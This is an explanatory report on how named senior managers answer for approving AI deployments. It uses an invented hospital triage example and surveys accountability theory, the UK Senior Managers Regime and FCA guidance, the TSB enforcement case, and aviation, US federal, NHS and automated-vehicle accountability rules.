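# Senior accountability for high-stakes AI: how technical risk information reaches the managers who approve deployment

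## What does it mean to be accountable for an AI deployment?

Senior accountability for AI means that a named senior person, the accountable manager, must explain an organisation's decision to release or use an AI system and can face consequences for it. That decision is the deployment approval. The accountable manager usually did not build or test the system, so she relies on information from the people who did.

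Both developers and deployers of AI face this problem, and some organisations are both. Developers build AI systems, including frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. Deployers use AI systems in their own work, as when a bank decides whom to lend to or a hospital decides which patients to watch. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah et al., 2025) found that 71% of US non-federal acute care hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, defined as software, linked to the electronic health record, that classifies patients or gives them a risk score. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) describes the governance of such models as an emerging priority for boards.

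### Four meanings of "responsible"

A data analyst is responsible for testing a tool because testing it is her job. A committee is responsible for the purchase because it has the right to approve or reject it. The chief executive is responsible because the board or a newspaper will want her explanation. The hospital is responsible because a court can order it to pay. "Responsible" has a different meaning in each case, and a good deal of confusion about AI governance comes from switching between these meanings. English also has the word "accountability", but the political scientist Mark Bovens points out that French, German, Japanese and some other languages have no exact equivalent. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) supplied the definition that much later work on AI borrows.

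Responsibility here means a person's part in the work and its results. Thompson (2017) gives the two standard conditions for moral responsibility in *Designing Responsibility*: the person's act or omission helped cause the outcome, and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Many people can meet both conditions for the same outcome. Authority is the right to decide. Accountability is the duty to answer for a decision to somebody who can question and judge it, and it depends on a person's position as much as her conduct. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) observe in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that an organisation or a law may make someone accountable for a harm she did not directly cause, because of her rank, her ability to explain or her ability to pay.

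Liability is legal responsibility, including sanctions. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) treats it as a part of accountability, but being accountable does not always mean being liable. The law may hold the organisation liable but none of the individuals in it, or it may hold nobody liable. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum coined the phrase "ownership without liability" in 1996 for software companies that kept the rights to their products while disclaiming responsibility in the terms of service.

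### Who answers, to whom, and for what

Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a superior, a board, a court or a journalist. AI researchers still start from this definition, as *Follow the Norm* (2026) does. It lets one check a claim that someone is accountable by identifying who answers, to whom, for what, by what standard and with what consequence. People most easily forget the standard. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who counts making and applying norms for judging conduct as part of accountability.

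A manager who approves an AI deployment is usually accountable to more than one body. A hospital manager may answer to her board for the money, to a regulator for compliance with the law and, if she is a doctor, to a disciplinary tribunal for her professional conduct. Each body wants different information and applies its own standard, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. British financial regulators, for instance, ask whether a manager took reasonable steps to prevent a breach. The consequences can include a fine, a forced resignation, a ruined reputation or a veto of the decision. A manager is accountable only if some consequence is possible, even if none follows.

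Accountability is a form of control that works by having people explain their conduct afterwards. It can also influence decisions before a deployment, because a manager who expects a hard question about a missing test has a reason to ask for the test first. Several related practices fall short of accountability. Publishing a long report on a model informs the public, but does not by itself make the developer accountable, because there may be no particular body in a position to question the developer. Consulting patients before a purchase is participation, and ordering a manager to postpone a launch is a form of control that does not depend on an explanation.

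### One purchase, from developer to ward

Suppose a hospital wants to buy an AI tool for its emergency department, where a triage nurse now decides the order in which doctors see patients. The tool would read each patient's vital signs, complaint and earlier medical records, and rank everyone in the waiting room by urgency. Nurses could overrule it. The hospital's chief medical officer decides whether to approve the deployment and is the accountable manager. This case is invented, but hospitals commonly buy models. Among US hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, Chang and colleagues found that 80% used models from the vendor of their records system, while 50% used some they had developed themselves.

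| Step | Who acts | What they know | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | The developer's engineers | The training data, the design choices and the weaknesses they noticed | What to build, what to disclose, which uses to warn against |
| Procurement | The hospital's buyers and lawyers | The price, the contract and the developer's claims | Which products to shortlist, which information to demand |
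| Technical testing | The hospital's data analysts | How the tool ranked a sample of the hospital's past patients | Which tests to run and how to report them |
| Risk review | Clinical safety, privacy and legal staff | What could go wrong on the ward and which safeguards exist | Whether to recommend the tool, and on what conditions |
| Approval | The chief medical officer | A summary of the earlier steps, and the hospital's needs and budget | Yes, no, or yes with conditions |
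| Use | Triage nurses and doctors | The patient in front of them, and little about the tests | Whether to follow the ranking for this patient |
| Monitoring | Analysts and ward managers | What happened to patients after the tool arrived | Whether to raise an alarm, but not whether to switch the tool off |

An important fact can get lost as it passes between the people in the table. The tool relies on earlier records, so it ranks patients less reliably when they have none, as with tourists or people new to the country. The engineers note this in the technical documentation, and the buyers, who are comparing prices, pass the documentation on. The analysts run a local evaluation, which the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) describes as essential. This means checking the model on the hospital's own patients and not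 just on a generic dataset. But the analysts sample only patients with complete records, because those are the easiest to score. The risk reviewers ask what happens when the tool is wrong and note that a nurse can overrule it. The chief medical officer reads that the tool did well in local tests and that human oversight is in place. When a nurse later sees a ranking for a patient with no earlier records, the nurse doesn't know that the missing history makes the ranking less reliable.

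No one in this case lied or skipped a step, but the officer with authority over the system's use in this hospital did not know about its weakness. The engineers who knew had no say in whether or how the hospital used it.

### When no one seems to own the outcome

Suppose the patient waits too long and dies. The engineers documented the limitation, the analysts tested what they had, the nurse followed the list the hospital had told her to use, and the chief medical officer approved a tool that had passed its review. Thompson (1980) argued that when many government officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it is hard to assign moral responsibility for it to any of them. He called this the problem of many hands. Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996 and later, with Cooper and other colleagues, extended it to machine learning. One group defines the task, another chooses the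 data, a third trains and compares models, and all of them may be building on a general-purpose model trained by a different company. If that company left the intended use vague, it may be partly to blame.

When many people contributed to a decision, a forum has four options, according to Bovens. It can pursue the organisation as a whole, which avoids having to establish who did what but may have no consequences for any individual. It can blame every member equally, which would treat the analyst like the chief medical officer. It can judge each person by their own contribution, as medical tribunals do, which is the fairest option but requires someone to reconstruct all the contributions. Or it can hold the person at the top of the hierarchy accountable for everyone. Senior accountability is mostly this last strategy. It is quick and clear, but punishing the person at the top is open to a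 moral objection, since they may have contributed rather little.

Thompson is less troubled by the objection than one might expect, because he thinks that many of the excuses officials make are bad ones. One such excuse is "if I hadn't approved it, someone else would have". If it works for one person, it works for every possible replacement, and then no one is responsible. But he concedes that after a major organisational failure, the blame that individuals fairly deserve may add up to less than the harm. He therefore proposes designating particular people in advance to oversee how the organisation works and to make or recommend changes, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they neglect the task. He admits the irony that this creates more hands, "but with more precisely defined responsibilities".

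It is hard to tell whether hospitals have one person who owns the approval of an AI deployment. In the 2024 data that Chang and colleagues analysed, 74% of hospitals said that several entities were accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. A dedicated committee or task force was the most common answer (66%), while 60% named department leaders and 55% a designated senior executive. Having several evaluators is not a fault in itself, and Chang and colleagues compare it to the practice in finance of having front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each review a model. But the survey question was about evaluation, and a hospital with four evaluating bodies may or may not have one person who owns the approval.

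### When the approver cannot check the work

Naming one manager establishes who must answer for a deployment, but it does not help her understand what she is approving, and it makes any gap in her understanding more serious. A chief medical officer, for example, can read the analysts' report but cannot rerun the analysis, and she will not learn from the report which patients were missing from the sample unless an analyst thought to mention it.

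Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, describe a similar case lower down the hierarchy. A personnel officer ranks job applicants with a software tool that her managers encourage her to use. When someone demands her reasons, she truthfully answers that she had little time and that the tool's rating looked like the fairest basis available. But nobody had properly trained her in the tool's limitations, and the tool was unsuited to the post she was filling, so no reasonable listener should find her reasons satisfactory. Loi and Spielkamp call this acceptance through ignorance. The description fits a senior approver just as well, although she has more power to demand better information.

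Ignorance does not automatically excuse the chief medical officer. On Thompson's account, it excuses an executive only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. She can be at fault without having foreseen the particular error, as long as she should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. The chief medical officer could hardly have predicted the problem with blank records, but she could have asked which patients the tool works less well for and who had checked.

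Machine learning makes fault harder to establish, even after something has gone wrong. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its developers can say they predicted some errors when it misclassifies a patient, and can call it a "bug" when accuracy in practice falls well below 94%. The approver can therefore learn little from a single bad outcome about whether her specialists misinformed her. She could appoint someone to check them, but Thompson sees a tension between the independence and the knowledge a good overseer needs, because the most useful knowledge of an organisation comes from long experience inside it and from friendships with colleagues.

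The US hospital data give some indication of how limited this information can be. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health technology, typically the chief information officer. Yet 15% of hospitals answered "don't know" when asked whether they had evaluated their predictive models for accuracy, 21% when asked about bias, and 18% when asked about monitoring after introduction. The survey asked only whether each check had taken place, which is much easier to know than what the check found. However, only about half of the hospitals responded, and the respondents were not necessarily the people who approve deployments.

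### Residual risk, and why a manager decides

Suppose instead that the warning about blank records does reach the chief medical officer. She has the tool flag such patients and requires a nurse to assess them separately. The tool may still push a seriously ill patient down the list. This is the residual risk, the risk that remains after the organisation has applied all its safeguards. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision by an authorised person to proceed despite a stated residual risk. ISO (2022), in ISO/IEC 27005, a standard on information security risk, lists approval by risk owners and acceptance of residual risks under separate headings. The distinction matters because a manager can find a set of safeguards sensible and still refuse to accept the remaining risk. The form must state that risk, because otherwise a signature doesn't show what the manager accepted.

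Analysts understand the tool better than the manager does, but the decision to deploy it also depends on value judgments. A good test can estimate how often the tool misranks patients and whether nurses alone do better, but not whether shorter waits for most people justify a rare, dangerous delay for a few, or whether spending the same money on another nurse would do more good. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a typical way of scoring risk, which multiplies the likelihood of an impact by its size. Analysts can estimate the likelihood, but to put a size on the impact, somebody has to judge how bad one death is compared with many long waits. Somebody also has to decide how high a score the hospital will tolerate. The decision goes to a manager because an analyst, who might judge these things as wisely as anyone, has no authority to spend the hospital's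 budget or expose patients to danger on its behalf.

"Acceptance" is an odd word for this, because the manager accepts a risk that falls on patients, who have not agreed to it. That is a strong reason to make the manager answer to someone who does not depend on the project's success.

### A principle that leaves the mechanism open

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), now under revision, is a widely known attempt to put such principles in writing. It states that an organisation's executive leadership "takes responsibility for decisions about risks associated with AI system development and deployment". This statement fills in two of the five blanks: what leaders answer for, which is decisions about risk, and who answers, though only loosely, because "executive leadership" is a group. The statement specifies no forum, standard of conduct or consequence.

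The companion playbook suggests that management "can" declare how much risk it will tolerate, support competent risk executives, and delegate power and resources down the management chain, and that organisations "can" set up board committees. NIST also notes that some organisations give a designated officer the authority and budget to look after their AI systems. All of this is optional because NIST intends the framework to be voluntary and to suit organisations of every size and sector. It would be hard to prescribe the same committee for a hospital chain and a ten-person company.

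The playbook rightly suggests that organisations document who is ultimately responsible for the AI's decisions and whether that person is aware of its intended uses and limitations. But a hospital could write down "the executive committee" and "yes", and a voluntary framework would not require it to show how the committee learned about those uses and limitations.

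## How do British financial rules make named managers answer for AI?

NIST's voluntary framework leaves each organisation to decide who answers for a system, to whom and with what consequence. British law decides this for financial firms. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime (Senior Managers Regime) makes named people in banks, insurers and other financial firms answerable to a regulator for defined areas of the business. The regime began in 2016. According to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), detailed requirements went into legislation because confidence in oversight of the industry was low after the financial crisis.

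Two regulators run the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the safety and soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets. Both regulate large banks. Neither has written a separate rulebook for AI, so the regime's effect on AI depends on how well its general rules on personal accountability fit the technology.

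### How a manager becomes answerable

Suppose the director of lending at a British bank approves the deployment of an AI tool that accepts or rejects applications for personal loans. Under British financial rules, she was accountable for the outcome well before she saw the tool.

The regime starts from a list of senior management functions, the roles that count as senior. SMF1 is the chief executive, SMF4 the chief risk officer and SMF24 the head of operations. SMF18 is a catch-all, which Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6* defines as overall responsibility for any area the firm has not allocated to another approved senior manager. A firm can't avoid the regime by giving an important manager an obscure title, because the test in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 is whether the person manages something that could have serious consequences for the firm or for wider British interests.

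Before the director of lending starts her role, the bank must assess whether she is fit and proper for it and obtain the regulator's approval. The median decision time fell from 62 days in the winter of 2024–25 to 28 days a year later, according to *PS12/26* (2026), the PRA's policy statement on that year's reforms. The regulator's approval does not cover the tools that she will later approve.

The bank also writes a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what she answers for, and a management responsibilities map, which shows how responsibilities fit together across the firm. These documents partly solve the problem of many hands. If borrowers are harmed, an investigator can start from a record of who was in charge of lending, and the bank will find it harder to dispute who that was.

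The last part is the duty of responsibility, which lets a regulator take action against the director personally if the bank breaks a rule in her area. The regulator must show that she failed to take the steps someone in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. A regulator can also act against her under the conduct rules for senior managers, which require her to take reasonable steps to keep her business under effective control and in compliance with regulation. Where the FCA's Consumer Duty applies, she must also act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

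Whether a manager is held responsible depends mostly on the flexible phrase "reasonable steps". The PRA considers, among other things, how long the manager had been in the role and how much time she had to act. The FCA's guidance on its conduct rules emphasises personal culpability, meaning that she acted deliberately or fell below the standard that would be reasonable in the circumstances. A director who inherited a faulty tool last week would be judged differently from one who approved it two years ago and never looked at the results.

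### What the 2026 reform changed

Both regulators published changes to the regime on 22 April 2026, and most took effect two days later. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) describes the aim as a more efficient and proportionate regime with strong individual accountability. The changes mostly concern paperwork and timing.

| Part of the regime | Before | After the first phase of reform |
|---|---|---|
| Covering an unexpected vacancy | A stand-in could serve for 12 weeks, and the regulator had to approve a successor within that time | The firm must submit a complete application within 12 weeks, and the regulator then has up to three months to decide |
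| Conduct of a stand-in | The senior managers' conduct rules did not apply to an unapproved stand-in | They apply from the start |
| Updated statements and maps | The firm sent them in as responsibilities changed | The firm sends the latest version within six months of a significant change |
| Criminal record checks | No more than three months old at application | No more than six months old, and unnecessary for moves within a group |
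| Guidance on reasonable steps | General guidance, without detail on AI | The PRA left it as it was |

Because of the six-month window, the regulator's copy of a statement may be out of date after a bank moves an AI tool from one executive to another. But the PRA kept the rule that the firm's own documents must be comprehensive and current "at all times". It also brought controlling shareholders, and where appropriate their representatives, into the regime if they have significant influence over a firm's daily management.

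A second phase needs legislation, which the government intends to introduce when parliamentary time allows. HM Treasury wants to let regulators accept notification instead of prior approval for some senior appointments. It also plans to remove the detailed provisions on statements of responsibilities from the Act, so that regulators can set their own requirements. The government and regulators aim to halve the regime's burden. Some respondents to the Treasury's consultation objected that group headquarters might press firms to appoint unsuitable people, or that responsibilities might become diluted without the statutory requirements. The government replied to the first objection that managers appointed by notification would have the same duties as other senior managers, and that regulators could still require prior approval at particular firms.

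None of this changes the standard a regulator would use to judge the director of lending. For AI, the most important part of the April reform is probably the decision not to change the guidance on reasonable steps, because managers were hoping it would become more detailed.

### Who answers for AI used in lending

The FCA and PRA told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that firms do not need a dedicated senior management function for AI. According to Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI*, the FCA consulted on whether to prescribe a responsibility for AI, add AI to existing statements of responsibilities or write specific guidance.

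According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, attention will often fall on the head of operations, who usually runs the technology, and the chief risk officer, who usually oversees risk controls. But every senior manager is responsible for meeting the firm's obligations in their own area, whatever tools the firm uses. The manager responsible for credit applications answers for AI that decides them, and the manager responsible for insurance claims answers for AI that handles them. Addleshaw Goddard thinks it unlikely that either could avoid responsibility by blaming the colleagues in charge of technology and risk.

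A good argument for this arrangement is that a chief AI officer might understand the lending tool better than the director of lending does, but would have no authority over whom the bank lends to, and the director would have an excuse to stop asking about the tool. The drawback is that several people may each be partly answerable for one failure. Addleshaw Goddard gives the examples of a manager who approved a tool but was not responsible for its later performance, and a colleague in another department who understood the technology better than anyone in the affected area. The regime has no formula for dividing responsibility between them. Grant Thornton's *Mills Review* proposes writing AI oversight into the statement of responsibilities of each manager who has any. The firm expects that to be most managers.

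Banks also have to manage model risk, the risk of harm from relying on a model that is wrong or that staff misuse. The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23 covers this risk. Solicitors Journal's *Governing AI across the financial services sector* describes the 2023 principles as technology-neutral, but with factors relevant to AI deliberately included. Addleshaw Goddard summarises the regulators' position as being that SS1/23 and the Senior Managers Regime already cover AI. Together, they create two responsibilities. Somebody senior, most obviously the chief risk officer, has to answer for whether the bank inventories, tests and reviews its models properly. The director of lending still has to answer for the decision to use a particular model on particular borrowers.

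### The TSB precedent

The closest precedent for an AI approval is a computer migration at the British bank TSB, which did not involve AI. In April 2018 TSB moved its corporate and customer services to a new platform. *PRA fines former TSB CIO under SMCR rules over IT failures* (Jones, 2023) reports that the data migrated successfully. However, the platform failed immediately, affecting 5.2 million customers, some of whom waited more than six months for normal service. TSB paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*. In December 2022 the two regulators jointly fined the bank £48.65 million.

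The PRA then fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, on 13 April 2023 for breaching Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2, which requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their business complies with regulation. PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) sets the penalty at £116,600, reduced by 30% to £81,620 because he agreed to settle early. The notice covers conduct from 7 March 2016 to 22 April 2018, so the PRA considered the two years before the failure, not just the final decision to go ahead.

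The PRA fined Abarca even though TSB had outsourced the building of the platform to another company. It explained that his responsibilities included the bank's compliance with the rules on outsourcing and its key outsourcing relationship. He failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed and supervised the arrangement properly. Doyle Clayton's *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank* (2023) describes the case as the first enforcement action under the senior managers' conduct rules and concludes that statements of responsibilities matter. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *IT migration and outsourcing lessons from the latest SMCR enforcement case* (2023), Abarca held SMF18, the catch-all function. This is some evidence for the regulators' view that they can hold a manager accountable for a technology failure without creating a new function for the technology.

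The PRA also found that he should not have given TSB's board assurance in the way he did, according to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*. When a chief information officer tells the board that a system is ready, the board will usually assume that he has checked, and it has few ways of finding out otherwise.

The findings imply several questions that a manager in his position should have been able to answer, though the conduct rule itself doesn't list any. What had the supplier done to show that the platform would work once customers were using it, and not only that the data would arrive intact? Had anyone at TSB examined that evidence independently of the supplier? Did the bank check throughout the project that the supplier could do the job, or only at the end? Before he reassured the board, what was his confidence based on, and what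 was still unproven?

These questions apply quite directly to the lending tool. If the vendor reports that the tool is accurate, the director of lending needs to know whose applicants it was tested on, who checked the result, and which kinds of applicant were missing from the test. The hospital officer in the earlier triage example failed to ask who was missing.

The precedent has limits, though. Abarca settled, so no tribunal ruled on how far reasonable steps extend. The PRA could also rely on existing outsourcing rules, which would help it with an AI tool bought from a vendor but less with one built by the bank's own staff. And the TSB failure was obvious, whereas a lending tool can wrongly reject one group of borrowers for a long time before anyone notices. That makes it harder to say when a reasonable manager would have stepped in.

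### Parliament asks how much assurance is enough

The Treasury Committee took up this uncertainty in a report of 20 January 2026. It concluded that the regulators were not doing enough about the risks of AI in finance, and it called for AI-specific stress tests and for bringing major AI and cloud providers under the rules for critical third parties. It also wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what level of assurance senior managers must have if they are to answer for harm that AI causes.

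The second demand addressed the main difficulty. Addleshaw Goddard reports evidence to the Committee that some senior managers struggled to assess the risks of complex and opaque tools, especially the risks to consumers. Others were apparently reluctant to adopt AI because they were unsure of their personal liability. If so, vague rules can lead cautious managers to reject useful tools and less cautious ones to approve tools they don't understand.

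A week later the FCA launched the Mills Review, an inquiry into the long-term effects of AI on retail finance. In its response, *FCA review into the long term impact of AI in retail financial services*, the industry body TheCityUK asked for targeted clarity on how the Senior Managers Regime applies to specific uses of AI, particularly where unregulated technology companies are part of the supply chain. Some of its members favoured non-binding worked examples, while others wanted further clarification only where there was evidence of a clearly defined problem.

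In March 2026 the FCA responded to the Committee by committing to publish examples of good and poor practice rather than make rules. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) traces the resulting publication to that commitment and describes an online survey in which firms could suggest what the examples should cover. The Mills Review, published in July, studied how AI could reshape retail finance by 2030. The FCA said it was putting six of the review's seven priority recommendations into its current work, but it declined to create the public AI service for financial guidance that the seventh proposed. Grant Thornton, discussing the review, warns boards that reasonable steps could be "tricky to evidence".

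On 13 October, a few days before the guidance came out, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the Committee that the regulator was not seeking new powers over AI. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), his priority was to make full use of its existing ones.

### What the FCA found in October 2026

The FCA published its guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October. It draws on the regulator's supervision of firms, its discussions with industry and its AI Lab, where firms can test systems with the regulator's involvement. Its 20 short case studies cover consumers, governance and operational resilience. The guidance covers tools that a firm builds, buys, receives as part of another product or gives to staff to support their decisions, so the bank can't exclude its lending tool just because a vendor supplied it.

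The FCA considers it good practice for each senior manager to be accountable for AI in their own area and to own the risks from the design stage onwards. Senior managers need not be technical experts, but according to a briefing on Mondaq (2026), they must understand enough to oversee the AI and challenge what they are told. The FCA also expects them to seek any information and expertise they lack. A director of lending who isn't a data scientist therefore has a reason to ask for help, and her lack of expertise would be a poor defence if she hadn't asked.

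The guidance also covers the board, which should set the firm's overall AI strategy and risk appetite and regularly receive information that lets it monitor outcomes. Compliance, risk and internal audit staff should have the expertise to question a deployment and the authority to intervene. The Mondaq briefing adds that a firm should be able to name, for the regulator, the person who oversees a model day to day and the person ultimately accountable for its deployment.

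The most basic failing was that some firms deployed AI tools before establishing how to govern them. National Law Review reports that when risks emerged, staff had no clear way to raise a problem or challenge a decision, and that adding governance later left gaps in accountability. Some firms also had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in their records. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a manager who asked good questions but kept no record of the answers will find it hard to show that she took reasonable steps.

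Other firms accepted vendors' assurances without challenging or testing them. The TSB case involved a similar weakness, which the PRA had made public with its fine three years earlier. The FCA holds that a firm remains accountable for AI services it outsources.

Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA was also concerned that firms can rely on human review and gain a false sense of comfort while the problem in the model remains. If the bank's staff regularly have to overturn the tool's rejections of good applicants, the director of lending should ask whether to change the tool or the way the bank uses it.

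One firm did better by setting up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses of AI before deployment, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Such a panel can provide independent challenge, meaning review by people who do not depend on the proposal going ahead. Another firm used AI to reword its replies to complaints. Before using the new wording, it ran a modest test of the result it cared about, and a sample of consumers found the wording clearer.

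### Is "reasonable" any clearer?

The FCA says the guidance creates no new requirements. The examples are illustrative, and each firm must still decide what is proportionate for its own use of AI. But lawyers have advised firms to take the examples seriously. Lewis Silkin expects them to indicate what supervisors will ask, and *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* (Davidson, 2026) reported warnings from lawyers that supervision and enforcement would follow. The legal standard has not changed, but a manager who ignores a published example of poor practice will find it harder to argue that she could not have known better.

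Rundle (2026), a partner at the law firm BCLP, made the opposite complaint in the opinion piece *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, arguing in November that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects. He has a point, given that the Committee asked for the level of assurance expected of senior managers. Advice to understand a tool, test the vendor's claims and keep a route for escalation covers the kinds of steps the director of lending should take, but not how much testing is enough or what error rate she may accept.

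The law firm Addleshaw Goddard devised a hypothetical case in which a senior manager approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot. Her advisers warn that it may behave unexpectedly in some cases because of limitations that nobody can yet overcome, and her firm adopts imperfect safeguards. Average processing time falls from a month to two days, and in 95% of cases customers get the same outcome as before. In the other 5%, the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but concedes that the matter is arguable under the present rules.

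Her defence would depend heavily on what she could have learned before approving the tool. At a lender with 10,000 applications a year, 5% is 500 people, and she cannot tell from a warning that the tool may misbehave "in some cases" whether to expect five or 500. If a breakdown of the pilot data would have shown that the failures were concentrated among self-employed applicants, for example, a regulator could fairly ask why she never requested one. Her defence would be much stronger if no available test would have revealed the pattern and she had recorded the remaining uncertainty and arranged to monitor it. Addleshaw Goddard adds that detailed checks may be unrealistic when the tool is a vendor's proprietary black box. Such tools are hard to check, but that may also be a reason not to let them decide on loans.

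The regulators are taking the same approach to cyber risk. In November 2026 they opened a joint consultation on guidance that covers attacks using AI. The guidance would introduce no new rules, but A&O Shearman expects it to shape how supervisors judge whether senior managers took reasonable steps (*Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance*, 2026). The FCA has said it will update its AI examples as the technology develops. A contested enforcement case about an AI tool would probably clarify the standard more than further examples could, but a director of lending has to make her decision now, and a case could take years. The fine on Abarca came five years after TSB's migration.

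## Which other rules require a person or board to answer for a system's risk?

The Senior Managers Regime covers only financial firms, and it leaves open how much a manager must know before she approves a tool. Lawmakers and standards bodies have had to settle similar questions for aircraft, government computers, hospital software and self-driving cars. Some of their rules name an individual and list the documents she must have, while others hold a company or its board responsible for how information travels inside the company. The rules can be compared by whether they would have required somebody to tell the invented hospital officer that her triage tool worked badly for patients without earlier records, which she never learned.

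### Airlines and the executive who controls the money

US airlines must run a safety management system, a formal, organisation-wide way of finding and controlling hazards. The requirements are in Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations, eCFR's *Safety Management Systems* (2015). In 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) extended the requirements to charter operators and many aircraft manufacturers. Those already in business have until 28 May 2027 to put a system in place.

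Each company must identify an accountable executive who has final authority over its operations, controls the money and staff they need, and keeps ultimate responsibility for their safety. A safety manager who depends on someone else for a budget therefore can't hold the title. The executive signs the safety policy, which sets objectives, commits resources and tells employees how to report hazards. She must also review safety performance regularly and direct action where it falls short, and the managers she designates must report to her on how the system is working.

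Part 5 also requires a company to identify which levels of management may accept a safety risk. The company must define how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and before it introduces a safeguard, it must judge whether the remaining risk will be acceptable. But Part 5 does not reserve more serious risks for more senior managers, so a company could let the same middle managers accept all of them.

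The regulation is stronger on hazard reporting. Every company with more than one pilot needs a confidential system through which employees can report hazards without fear of reprisal, and some manufacturers must send the FAA a summary of those reports every six months. A company that finds a hazard in its operating environment must notify any business it works with that could address it. Under such a rule, an analyst who noticed the gap in the triage sample could have reported it confidentially, and her managers would have had to investigate.

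Part 5 contains no penalties of its own. The FAA enforces it through its general powers to fine companies and to suspend or revoke their certificates, so the accountable executive's personal risk comes mostly from action by her own board.

### Government computers and the official who accepts the risk

An accountable executive in aviation signs a policy for the whole company. US government agencies require a signature for each computer system before it operates. The procedure is in SP 800-37, NIST's guide to managing security and privacy risk, last revised in 2018. Government policy requires civilian agencies to follow it.

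The authorising official is the senior person who signs and formally assumes responsibility for operating the system. She usually controls the system's budget or runs the service that depends on it. Only a government employee can hold the role, so a contractor that built a system can't accept its risks on the public's behalf. The official may delegate nearly all of the preparation to a representative, but not the decision or the signature.

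SP 800-37 also requires the official to have an authorisation package before she decides. It contains an executive summary, the security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports on whether the safeguards work, and a plan of action that lists known weaknesses and the dates for fixing them. The official decides how independent the assessors must be. She can then refuse to authorise the system, or authorise it and set conditions and an expiry date. If she refuses to authorise a system that is already running, the agency must halt it.

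Of the six designs, this one comes closest to formal risk acceptance. An expiry date is especially useful because it makes the official reconsider weaknesses she previously accepted. But the package covers security and privacy, so a triage tool could receive full authorisation and still rank patients badly. SP 800-37 also sets no penalty for an official who signs carelessly, and leaves discipline to the agency and those who oversee it.

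### Hospital software and the clinician who signs the safety case

English rules for health software address harm to patients. NHS guidance describes two national standards mandated under the Health and Social Care Act 2012: DCB0129, for companies that make health IT systems, and DCB0160, for organisations that use them. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, manufacturers must manage clinical risk in proportion to the product, maintain safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer throughout development. A hospital that deploys the product must also have a safety officer.

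According to Safehand's unofficial guide, *The Clinical Safety Officer*, the officer must be a clinician with a current professional registration. The officer makes sure the organisation follows a suitable safety process and signs off the results. These include a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, and a safety case report, which presents the evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for its stated use. In an NHS account of one safety case, the officer used her clinical experience to judge whether the safeguards were appropriate and effective.

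She isn't the accountable manager, however. Safehand stresses that accountability stays with the organisation's top management, contrary to what people often claim. This division makes sense because a nurse or doctor with safety training can judge a hazard on the ward better than most chief executives, while the chief executive controls the money. But a hospital may end up naming the person who understands the risk without naming the committee that accepts it.

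These standards would probably have served the triage hospital better than any other rules here. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* states that any health organisation considering a product can request the manufacturer's safety documents and should receive them. The developer's engineers knew about the blank records, so they should have recorded the weakness in their hazard log. After reading that log, the hospital's own safety officer would have had to consider what the weakness meant for tourists and new arrivals in the waiting room.

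She can refuse to sign the documents the hospital needs, but management decides whether to launch the system. For some products, NHS England's Clinical Safety Group must also review the manufacturer's risk plan, safety case report and hazard log before it issues an authority to release, according to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*. An officer who signed recklessly would be more likely to face her professional regulator than a court. Both standards may soon change. A consultation on revising them has a closing date of 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

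### Self-driving vehicles and the crime of hiding a risk

Britain has a much harsher sanction for self-driving vehicles, and it concerns the information that companies give the government. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually a company, with general responsibility for keeping it safe and legal when it drives itself. The government may also require the company to nominate an individual, who must consent. That person is responsible for the information the company gives the government, not for the vehicle's safety as such.

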